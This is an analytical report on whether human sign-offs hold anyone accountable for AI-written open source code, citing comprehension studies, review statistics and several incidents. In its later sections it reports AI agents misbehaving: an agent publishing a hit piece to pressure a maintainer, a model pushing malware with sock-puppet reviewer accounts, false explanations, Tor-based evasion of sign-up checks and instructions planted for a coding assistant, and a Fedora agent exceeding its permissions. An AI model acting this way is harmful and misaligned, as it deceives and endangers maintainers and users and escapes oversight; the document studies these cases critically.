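- The signer can understand the change well enough to notice what is wrong with it.
- The signer spends the effort to look.
- If the change fails, somebody can trace the failure to the signer.
- The signer then loses something they value.

Many people check their work out of pride or habit, so being traceable and having something to lose matter mainly for those who otherwise wouldn't bother. For the sign-off on the driver fix to be real oversight, the submitter would have to know, or find out, that some valid packets are very short, and take the time to compare them with the new length check. When users complained two months later, the commit would also have to lead to a person who still cared what the maintainers thought, and the sign-off line doesn't show whether any of these conditions were met.

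### Understanding code that a model wrote

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much people learn from code that AI helped them write. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for doing several things at once in a program, which was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

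The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a signer most needs to catch a faulty patch. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

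| How the developer used AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Relied on AI more and more as the work went on | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking AI to fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

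People who let AI write the code and then studied it scored highest, so AI authorship doesn't by itself prevent understanding. They took only four or five minutes longer than people who handed over the whole task. But the study divided about 26 AI users among six patterns, so each average is based on a handful of people. The AI users also chose their own way of working, and curious developers may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes.

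The quiz covered a library, whereas a signer has to understand one particular patch. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested something closer to what a signer does. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an LLM. The researchers then planted small faults in both, such as a reversed condition (the kind of error Axboe's three human reviewers missed), and asked the participants to find them.

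On average, participants found 11% more of the faults and finished 20% faster when they had written the code themselves than when an LLM had generated it. The difference is fairly modest, but each task involved only a single method, and a large patch might widen it. People who relied heavily on the LLM and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code. Some of the others may have been right, but a submitter's sincere statement that they understand a patch is probably weaker evidence than it sounds.

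*(Im)Paired Programming (2026)* tested how well people understood code they had built with a coding agent, which does more of the work than a chat assistant. Agent users completed the first task more accurately than the other participants but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the code without the agent, they did little better than the others, despite their head start. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. A maintainer therefore can't infer from a correct patch that its submitter could repair it.

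The evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, of 15 people working on an existing codebase, GitHub Copilot improved performance but not comprehension, although those who checked its output often understood the code better. *(Im)Paired Programming* found that people understood agent-written code better when it was simple.

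Oertel and colleagues didn't warn participants about the fault-finding task, because people who expect a test study harder. They cite three earlier memory experiments, each with 172 people, in which participants who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The disadvantage almost disappeared when participants knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the aid. These experiments weren't about code, but they give some support to the idea behind accountability rules, that people pay more attention when they expect somebody to question them later.

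### How much effort do submitters spend?

An outside contributor in the Mojo thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* explained why people may not spend much time on a contribution. Writing two small text functions by hand, with tests, would take about an hour, and the maintainers might then reject them for reasons the contributor couldn't have known. Asking AI to write them and reviewing the draft would take about five minutes. The contributor pointed out that the maintainer has to review the result either way.

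This is sensible from the contributor's side, since spending an hour on each patch is wasteful if maintainers reject many of them anyway. But the five minutes have to cover both generation and human review, which leaves little time to consider how the functions should handle unusual text.

Submitters can also stop making an effort after they submit. De Icaza and Stenberg have both encountered submitters who answer reviewers with pasted AI replies. Suppose the driver's maintainer asks whether a valid packet could be shorter than the new limit. The submitter pastes the question into the model that wrote the check, then sends back its confident reply that none could. The maintainer could have gotten that reply faster by using the model directly, and still has no person's judgment on the question because both the check and the reply came from the model.

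A submitter who pastes an AI-written reply may still understand the contribution, since some people use AI to express in English what they already know. Neither de Icaza nor Stenberg counts how often submitters paste such replies. Their accounts are mainly evidence that a project can have a named person in every conversation and still not get that person's judgment.

In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a thread on a forum for the Julia programming language, the submitter and the reviewer disagreed about what it means to check AI-generated code. The submitter argued that a person can keep AI honest by asking whether it has faked any tests or taken shortcuts, but admitted forgetting to ask at the very end. The reviewer closed the pull request as slop and asked the submitter to review and understand the code before trying again. The reviewer added that anyone who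 wanted 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests could generate it without a contributor.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes that coding agents made to speed up software. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also merged its work. These people merged 209 of the 306 changes within an hour of opening the pull request, and 97% of those 209 have no human comments.

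Somebody may have read the code carefully before opening a pull request, even if nobody commented on it afterward. But the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound as an image, seems to have missed a mistake in a 19-line fix that was merged after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store the results of a calculation so that the program wouldn't repeat it. It checks whether stored results exist but never records which audio they belong to, so the program still repeats the calculation every time it draws from decoded audio.

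### What a second reader adds

A careless sign-off does less damage if a maintainer then reviews the patch properly. Qi and colleagues compared how often someone other than the author approved agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. They studied 2,012 pull requests of all kinds that five repositories received in the first half of 2025 and, separately, 358 performance fixes from a wider set.

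| | All kinds, agent | All kinds, human | Performance fixes, agent | Performance fixes, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% | 52% | 59% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% | 24% | 41% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% | 40% | 79% |

Maintainers in these projects didn't approve everything agents sent them. Once somebody had approved a pull request, it was nearly always merged, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The similar merge rates are little help in judging how careful the approvals were, because approval normally leads to a merge.

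Much of the remaining gap comes from people who merge their own work. In the five repositories, 61% of human pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged anyway, usually by their author, compared with 12% of unapproved agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues removed known AI-written work from the human group, so these figures don't show trusted developers merging unread AI code, but they do show how easily it could happen. If a regular contributor with merge rights uses AI under their own name, their sign-off may be the only check the code gets.

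Even the first row of the table overstates human attention. In crewAI, a project for building groups of AI agents, the maintainer's account commented on 220 of the 283 agent pull requests with reviews labeled as written by a crew of AI agents. Of those pull requests, 162 had no other comments except the author's.

crewAI also provides an unusually clean comparison. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved this version in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The reviewer may have valued having a person to answer for the change, or may simply not have been reading Devin's pull requests. In either case, the code wasn't what made the difference.

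*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found that a statistical model could predict acceptance quite accurately from what was visible when a pull request was opened, such as its description, size and repository. This is weak evidence that review seldom changes the outcome, because clear descriptions may accompany better code, and when projects accept most pull requests, a model can score well by usually predicting a merge.

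Qi and colleagues ran 30 approved and merged fixes to check whether they worked. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the submitter had claimed, and nine had no significant effect or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention. In 28 cases, the tests submitted with the fix could also run on the old code. They passed on the old code in 17 of those cases, so a reviewer couldn't have used them to tell whether the fix did anything.

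The researchers picked fixes that they could build and measure, so these failure rates don't describe agents' work in general. The data end in October 2025. There is no matching test of human-written fixes, but people's changes also get merged with similar problems. An earlier study that Qi and colleagues cite found that about a fifth of commits to Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, made something significantly slower.

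Because reviewers know the rest of the project, they sometimes catch what a submitter missed. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments that reviewers left on specific lines of agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's method misses many such references. A comment like this might have corrected the driver fix, if another file showed which packets are valid. But a study that Farrag cites found that the median pull request had no line-by-line comments, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

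### Can anyone trace a bad patch?

A signer has reason to worry about a faulty patch only if somebody notices the fault and traces it to them. Git's records make the tracing easy, as in the driver example, whether or not AI wrote the faulty line.

It is less certain that anyone will notice the fault. Users complain about a crash or a lost packet, but the wavesurfer.js fix left the software working exactly as before, so they had no reason to report it. One of the merged fixes that Qi and colleagues tested, in a Java library, failed to find some stored items if a program had added them in descending order. The project later corrected this, but many of the other faults were found only because researchers looked for them. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and the submitter may have left by the time someone finds it.

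The most direct evidence on AI-written code would be a count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits. Researchers would have to find the commit that introduced each vulnerability, establish whether AI wrote it, and compare the rate with that of human-written commits. Existing records are good enough for the first step but not the other two, because so many submitters don't disclose their use of AI. A count based on disclosures would also reflect worst on submitters who were honest about using AI.

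Not disclosing AI use matters less for accountability than for research. Maintainers can hold the submitter of a bad patch responsible without knowing which tool they used. But without disclosure, they can't learn whether sign-offs on AI-written code fail more often than sign-offs in general.

### Three AI-written changes with a person behind them

Three well-known cases met the conditions to very different degrees. In the first, Sasha Levin submitted a kernel patch written by an LLM, and the maintainer who merged it was surprised to learn of its origin. LWN reported that the LLM also wrote the commit message, and that Levin reviewed and tested the patch before submitting it.

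Levin's sign-off was probably real oversight. He had about as much reason as anyone to be careful, since he was an experienced kernel developer sending a small change under his own name to people he would keep working with. But the maintainer had no chance to decide whether to look more closely, because he didn't know there was any reason to. A submitter can check a patch conscientiously and still give the maintainer a false impression of how it was made.

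In late 2025 Joel Reymont submitted a pull request of roughly 13,000 lines to the OCaml programming language. It added the information a debugger needs to connect a compiled program to its source code. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, Reymont supervised Claude Code for several days and wrote none of the code himself. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he acknowledged that he wouldn't have known how to build the feature but said he could follow and reason about the implementation. He added, "Any issues should be addressed to me."

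A developer replied that the work looked largely copied from OxCaml, a modified version of OCaml, and was missing the same features. Some files named another developer as their author. When people asked about this on the pull request, Reymont answered that the AI had decided to do it and that he hadn't questioned it. The maintainers rejected the change over copyright, a lack of people to review it, and a poor fit with how the project works.

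Reymont was easy to trace and openly accepted responsibility, but his understanding of the code was the weak point. Following an explanation of 13,000 lines takes much less understanding than finding the errors in them, and an incorrect author's name is among the easiest errors to find. He offered to answer for any problems, but the maintainers still had to find them.

The Node.js pull request that prompted a petition was even larger. Matteo Collina, a member of the project's technical steering committee, submitted it to add a virtual file system, which lets programs load files from memory as if they were on a disk. Collina's *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) puts it at almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files, while *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* (heise online) puts it at more than 21,000 lines.

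Collina disclosed from the start that he had built the 19,000-line contribution with Claude Code. He writes that he designed the architecture, left the repetitive parts to the AI and checked every line. He accepts responsibility for any bug or licensing problem, writing, "My name is on it." Reading the code once would take nearly 48 hours at 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review. That is possible over several months, but outsiders have only his word that he did it, and every other reviewer would need about as long.

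The petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asked the committee to vote against AI-assisted development. It argued in part that reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for an AI subscription. Fedor Indutny, who started it, feared that plausible code would pass a quick review without anyone examining its edge cases. Yet he also saw some value in the submitter's standing. Posting on Hacker News as indutny, he wrote that a careless pull request becomes less likely the longer someone has been with a project and the better they understand the code.

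The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, consulted lawyers and had no objection to people signing the DCO for AI-assisted work. Node.js contributors discussed the dispute at a summit in London, including the shortage of reviewers and whether a ban was feasible. In May, InfoQ (2026) reported that the committee was still expected to vote. The feature went ahead, and Mammino and Casciaro report in *What's new in Node.js 27* that it is in the test version released on 29 October 2026, where users no longer have to switch it on as an experiment.

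Collina's case comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and the project was willing to spend months on a patch similar in size to one that OCaml's maintainers turned away. His standing probably helped, but the two changes also differed in other ways, including the apparent copying in Reymont's. Collina argues that "I reviewed it" isn't enough. He would ask whether submitters can explain the design, answer feedback without going back to the AI, and maintain the code a year later, though reviewers can't check the last of these when the code is submitted.

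### Blame without control

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that a named person will act as a safeguard. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents involving automated systems, including the crash of Air France Flight 447. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, she argues, the operator can absorb the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

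If a submitter signs off on a patch they aren't able to judge and it later fails, the project can point to the submitter as the person responsible. The maker of the AI tool may then attract little attention, and nobody may ask whether the sign-off rule was realistic.

The comparison is weaker for volunteers, who choose both to use the tool and to send the patch. Unlike a pilot who has to deal with an autopilot's problem in mid-flight, a submitter who doesn't understand a patch can decide not to send it. The comparison fits better for an employee whose company expects them to use AI and to contribute a certain amount of code to open source projects. It may fit maintainers best, since they didn't choose the tool, have little time to review its output, and get users' complaints when something breaks.

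In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and identified two problems. The evidence suggests that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, yet the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is officially in charge. Green wants institutions to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

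A project that took this advice would want to know whether its contributors can find faults in AI-written patches of the size it accepts. The experiments on understanding suggest that this depends a good deal on how the contributors work. Green's argument applies only partly to open source, because he was writing about government decisions, which can be hard to test or undo. Maintainers can run a patch, review it again and remove it if it fails.

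The main reply to both critics is that liability can work among people who value their standing, as it long has among kernel maintainers. Standing also makes it easier to get patches merged. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, which Qi and colleagues cite, found that a submitter's past dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers mattered more for acceptance than including tests. Someone who loses that trust will have to work harder on every later patch, so it is reasonable to measure standing in hours of work.

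### When is checking worth the submitter's time?

An example with invented numbers shows how the four conditions interact. Suppose that reviewing an AI-written patch takes its submitter two hours, that 30% of such patches are bad, and that maintainers trace half of the bad ones back to the submitter, who then loses all standing with the project.

A regular contributor has standing worth 200 hours of work. If they send patches without checking them, they can expect to lose 0.30 × 0.5 × 200 = 30 hours' worth of standing per patch. A two-hour review that catches every fault would prevent that loss, so they have a strong reason to do it.

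Someone using a throwaway account risks losing only the time it takes to set up another, perhaps one hour. A perfect review would save them 0.30 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 hours, or nine minutes, so they have no selfish reason to spend two hours on it.

Suppose the regular can't really read the code, so their review lowers the share of bad patches only from 30% to 29%. The review saves them 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 hour but still takes two hours.

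| Submitter | Standing | Bad patches after review | Hours saved | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular who can read the code | 200 hours | 0% | 30 | 2 |
| Throwaway account | 1 hour | 0% | 0.15 | 2 |
| Regular who can't read the code | 200 hours | 29% | 1 | 2 |

A review is worth the submitter's time when the reduction in bad patches, multiplied by the chance of being traced and by the value of the submitter's standing in hours, exceeds the hours the review takes. If the review were perfect, standing worth about 13 hours would be enough, so liability could motivate even a fairly new contributor who hopes to stay. The regular contributor who can read the code would still find a review worthwhile if maintainers traced only one bad patch in 25.

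Heavier penalties achieve very little with a regular contributor who can't read the code. They would have to value their standing at 400 hours of their time to justify a review, which would still prevent only one bad patch in a hundred. Even if they cared enough about their reputation to do a full review, the project would receive almost the same code as if they had signed after a quick look.

They might also decide not to submit the patch. Even after a review, they would lose an expected 29 hours of standing per patch, so they would need a good reason to send it. Liability then filters who contributes, which protects the project from the 29% of patches that are bad but also loses the 71% that are good. The person with the throwaway account faces no such deterrent and can keep sending patches, while the maintainers bear nearly all the burden of reading them.

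Real submitters don't calculate like this, and many would check a patch even if nobody could trace it to them. They can also change some of the numbers in this calculation. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the few developers who questioned the AI about its code after it had finished understood far more than those who just accepted the code. If such questions let the struggling regular cut bad patches from 30% to 25%, the review would save five hours instead of one and be worth doing even if it took twice as long.

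## Who is accountable when an autonomous agent contributes?

An autonomous agent may submit a patch that nobody decided to send, whereas a person who signs a patch without reading it has at least made that decision. The agent often submits changes from its own account, and the project may never learn who the operator is, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent running.

Suppose an agent, rather than a programmer, notices that the network driver crashes on empty packets. It writes a length check and submits the patch while its operator is asleep. Nobody has asked whether a valid packet could be that short, and the maintainer will be the first person to read the code. The kernel's rules forbid the agent to sign off, but it could add the sign-off line anyway, and an automated check would accept it. When users complain two months later, the operator may have switched the agent off,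 or the same account may be running a different model.

An autonomous agent's sign-off meets none of the four conditions for real oversight unless a person has intervened. The risk of losing standing doesn't deter the agent, and its operator can open another account. A known person or team can answer for an automated tool, as the OpenInfra Foundation requires, so automation alone doesn't cause this problem.

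### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, the Python charting library. Willison (2026) took the crustacean emoji on the account's profile as a sign that it ran on OpenClaw, an open source program for running AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the pull request.

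In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent's task was also a "good first issue" for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and benchmarking it than writing the code would have taken. That effort is wasted on an agent that won't become a regular contributor.

The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. He saw the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worth merging, whoever submitted it.

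Several days later, nobody had claimed the agent. Shambaugh thought that a person might have told it to retaliate, or that the behaviour might have emerged from its "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both the operator and the agent could edit. He thought it made little difference, since either way people could now carry out targeted harassment with "zero traceability". A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people can pass off deliberate misconduct as a software error if nobody asks how much a human was involved. The objection is reasonable, because an operator who ordered the agent's post is more to blame than one who wasn't watching, even though the damage to Shambaugh was the same.

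The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open source scientific software. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack. Matplotlib's maintainers learned roughly how the agent worked, but they still couldn't identify anyone to hold responsible.

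### Fake reviewers in a government test

In a more serious case, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

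In the worst run, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It searched the site for software the machine might be downloading and chose a project whose developers had no connection to the test. It then opened a pull request containing hidden malware and presented the pull request as a fix for a crash. It wrote from its account, "I did a quick self-review and believe this is ready to merge."

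Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent edited the code to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A second account, also created by the agent, then posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, which shows that it planned to delay this comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

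The pull request had a submitter who claimed to have reviewed the code and a second reader who agreed, but a single model produced both. Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents and had begun to doubt his own conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with Claude's help. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

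More than one agent sometimes used the same account. An agent in one run left instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed them. Even a maintainer who had recognised the accounts as automated could not have told how many agents were behind them.

### Who accepted responsibility?

AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Its own security monitoring had detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, then told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. Those affected learned the truth because the operator chose to investigate and tell them.

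In its August report, AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. Some runs had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models attacked real targets under these conditions.

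The setup doesn't fully explain this behaviour, which AISI reports sometimes occurred even when agents had the instructions they needed. In October, both organisations examined the model's part in the incident. Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). AISI (2026) also investigated failures of alignment, but wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

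These statements give a fairly full public account of what went wrong, but they don't establish what each party would have owed if the maintainer had merged the malware. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, didn't immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking. The Cabinet Office also didn't say whether any of the affected parties were considering legal action.

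### A person's name on an agent's work

A familiar account name may not identify who is responsible for a contribution. In May 2026, Fedora developer Adam Williamson noticed that a contributor's account had assigned itself dozens of bugs it had no power to fix and closed others, apparently through an AI agent. The agent also sent an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, it kept posting generated replies until the maintainer gave in and merged the change, according to It's FOSS. The Anaconda team later reverted it, but two related changes had already been released.

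The contributor told Williamson that somebody had compromised his credentials. Williamson couldn't tell whether this was true, whether the contributor had been running the agent all along, or whether an intruder was still writing the emails. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the project revoked the account's group privileges. Fedora's policy makes the human contributor accountable, but the project's developers couldn't establish who that was.

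Williamson's initial review found nothing plainly malicious. An Anaconda developer wrote that the team had spent a lot of time on what looked like an eager newcomer, and that a patient attacker could look much the same. In the attack on the compression tool XZ, discovered in 2024, someone spent years making useful contributions to gain the maintainers' trust before adding a back door. An agent could greatly reduce the human effort this takes.

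### Banning agents, instructing them or welcoming them

Few policies bar unsupervised agents. Those that do include the policies of the code editor Zed; rust-analyzer, which helps code editors understand the Rust language; and Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network. Enforcing these rules, like enforcing bans on AI-written code, depends on recognising violations. Shambaugh could see that MJ Rathbun was an agent, but Demir couldn't tell whether the accounts he was arguing with were agents.

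Other projects address the agent directly, as QEMU does in its AGENTS.md file. llama.cpp and DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, also have instructions for agents. Such instructions work only if the agent reads and follows them.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether an agent obeys instructions not to cause harm. The researchers recreated the July attack with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet, and edited the summary Mythos 5 kept of its earlier work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, the model continued the attack in every sample, though it usually acknowledged the harm when asked directly. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

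A plain prohibition therefore worked much better than facts from which the model should have drawn its own conclusion, but it didn't always work. The result may not carry over to a project's instruction file, because the model was partway through a difficult hacking task and the order appeared in its own notes rather than in a stranger's repository. An agent fixing ordinary bugs might be more willing to stop, but it might also give a stranger's file less weight than its operator's request. Developers have good reason to train agents to be wary of instructions they come across. In the July incident, Mythos 5 itself hid instructions in a GitHub issue to manipulate the maintainer's coding assistant.

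Instruction files can also mislead AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often treated a CLAUDE.md file, which contains guidance for Anthropic's coding agent, as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. They considered this inference invalid because many human developers use coding assistants.

OpenClaw's maintainers take the opposite approach and welcome submissions from agents. People repeatedly asked Shambaugh why he didn't just merge the code if it was good, and the case for welcoming agents is similar. An agent may fix a bug that no volunteer wants to work on, and users benefit from the fix whoever wrote it. This is reasonable for a project whose maintainers have the time and tools to test submissions. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will certify where the code came from or repair it later, so those duties pass to the maintainers unless the operator accepts them.

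Few projects have gone that far in writing. At most nine of the policies that Hora and colleagues classified permit full automation.

### What each party could be made to do

| Party | What it can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop the agent, limit its access, withdraw or repair its changes | May be anonymous or not watching |
| Model developer | Change the model, add safeguards, cut off a customer | May see only part of the agent's activity, or none |
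| Hosting platform | Suspend accounts, remove content, notify users | The operator or agent can open new accounts |
| Maintainer who merges | Reject, revert or repair the change | Didn't choose the agent and may be unable to reach its operator |

The operator is the strongest candidate for accountability because it decides what the agent may do and can stop it. AISI ended its runs, tightened its controls on internet access, and began checking about 40,000 earlier test samples for similar behaviour. It had a public reputation to protect and answered to a government department. MJ Rathbun's operator faced neither pressure while anonymous. A project can ban a known operator, and an injured person can try to sue one, but an unknown operator would have to come forward voluntarily to be held accountable.

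A model developer can make misconduct less likely across many projects at once. Constantin reports that newer Claude models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from newer models suspecting that they are being tested, so agents in real use may not have improved as much. But the developer has limited control over any one agent. AISI had permission to disable the usual safeguards, and MJ Rathbun's operator divided the work among several companies' models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need an account that the developer could close. Nobody would normally expect the developer to maintain the code an agent contributes, for example by fixing a length check in a network driver.

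GitHub could act against the accounts in the July incident without knowing whether a person or an agent controlled them. It confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and suspended one of the agent's accounts. The agent appealed. It had used Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, and after Demir's warning it considered continuing under a new identity. A platform can make new accounts harder to create, but it can't vouch for the code that those accounts submit.

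The maintainer is the only one of the four whom a project can always find. A maintainer who merges the agent's driver fix takes on more responsibility than usual under the DCO. If no person has certified the patch, the maintainer can't rely on clause (c) and would have to use (a) or (b). The maintainer would do so knowing no more about the code's origin than the operator did. When users report that the driver is discarding valid packets, the maintainer will probably have to fix it.

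## What do projects add when a sign-off is not enough?

Maintainers may have to repair whatever they merge, so they have good reason to be careful about which submissions they read. In 2026, many added measures that don't depend on a submitter's promise. Some limit how many pull requests a stranger can have open, some ask for something harder to fake than a signature, and some have stopped taking code from outsiders.

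### How DataFusion fell behind

Apache DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a database that works out how to find the requested data. Its maintainers had already told submitters to check AI output. Under a draft of their AI policy, submitters should understand the core ideas of a change end to end and be able to defend it. The maintainers also ask submitters in the documentation to review their own pull requests.

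DataFusion's backlog of open pull requests still grew, from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 in all.

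Lamb believes most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review. He can't see how people worked, but 12 pull requests in three hours leaves less than 15 minutes for each, unless the submitter had prepared them beforehand. He thinks most submitters meant well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open source projects may not realise how much work this makes for others.

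He used to feel that anyone who had learned enough to open a pull request deserved a proper review. He even put newcomers first, because the project needed people to write code. By October, as Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, explains, long-standing contributors were often waiting weeks for him, and larger projects were progressing more slowly than he wanted. He decided to match his effort to the author's, and to give priority to four kinds of pull request:

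- those from people who actually use the software
- those from people who have contributed before
- those that other contributors have already approved
- those from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history on other projects

Whether a contributor uses the software is probably the best guide to whether they have checked a patch, and is much more useful than the age of their account. Users know what the software should do, and they have a reason to keep working on a fix until it is right.

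Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* also now limits people without write access (the power to change the project's code directly) to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. The maintainers decline contributions from fully autonomous agents. They use a script to label "prolific authors" who are probably putting little effort into each pull request, and they close those authors' pull requests more readily if the authors ignore review comments or reply with what is clearly unedited agent output.

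DataFusion also changed where its automated tests run. Apache's projects share computing capacity, and on the worst days in the autumn DataFusion's tests took more than seven hours to start. Submitters now run most of the tests in their own copy of the project, using capacity GitHub gives them, and the wait has fallen to minutes. DataFusion still runs the full tests before merging anything, so its maintainers don't have to trust a submitter's results.

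The other results are harder to judge. Lamb now asks for changes much more often, including on pull requests that somebody else has approved. He repeatedly asked one author to read the long comments in the code and rewrite them in their own words, and the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another patch went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 by the time the project merged it. Lamb chose these examples himself, and each took several rounds of review, which DataFusion is short of.

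On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the cap of three per person, but the total can still rise when the number of people is growing. Under that cap, 167 accounts are enough to keep 500 pull requests open.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository. Maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a bypass list (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026).

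Chiang's (2026) column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* describes two further changes. Since late June, maintainers have been able to let only collaborators open issues. Since 28 October, they have been able to automatically exempt people from the cap if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their pull requests.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a cap on open pull requests makes contributors choose which changes they want reviewed, so they judge their own work before a maintainer sees it. This is plausible, and it could work even on people who don't care about their reputation. If a submitter can have only three patches open, a bad one takes a place that a better one could have used. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards the user's limit.

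But the cap applies to each repository separately. Someone could keep three unread patches open in each of several hundred projects without reaching a limit anywhere. GitHub says it is exploring controls that would work across repositories.

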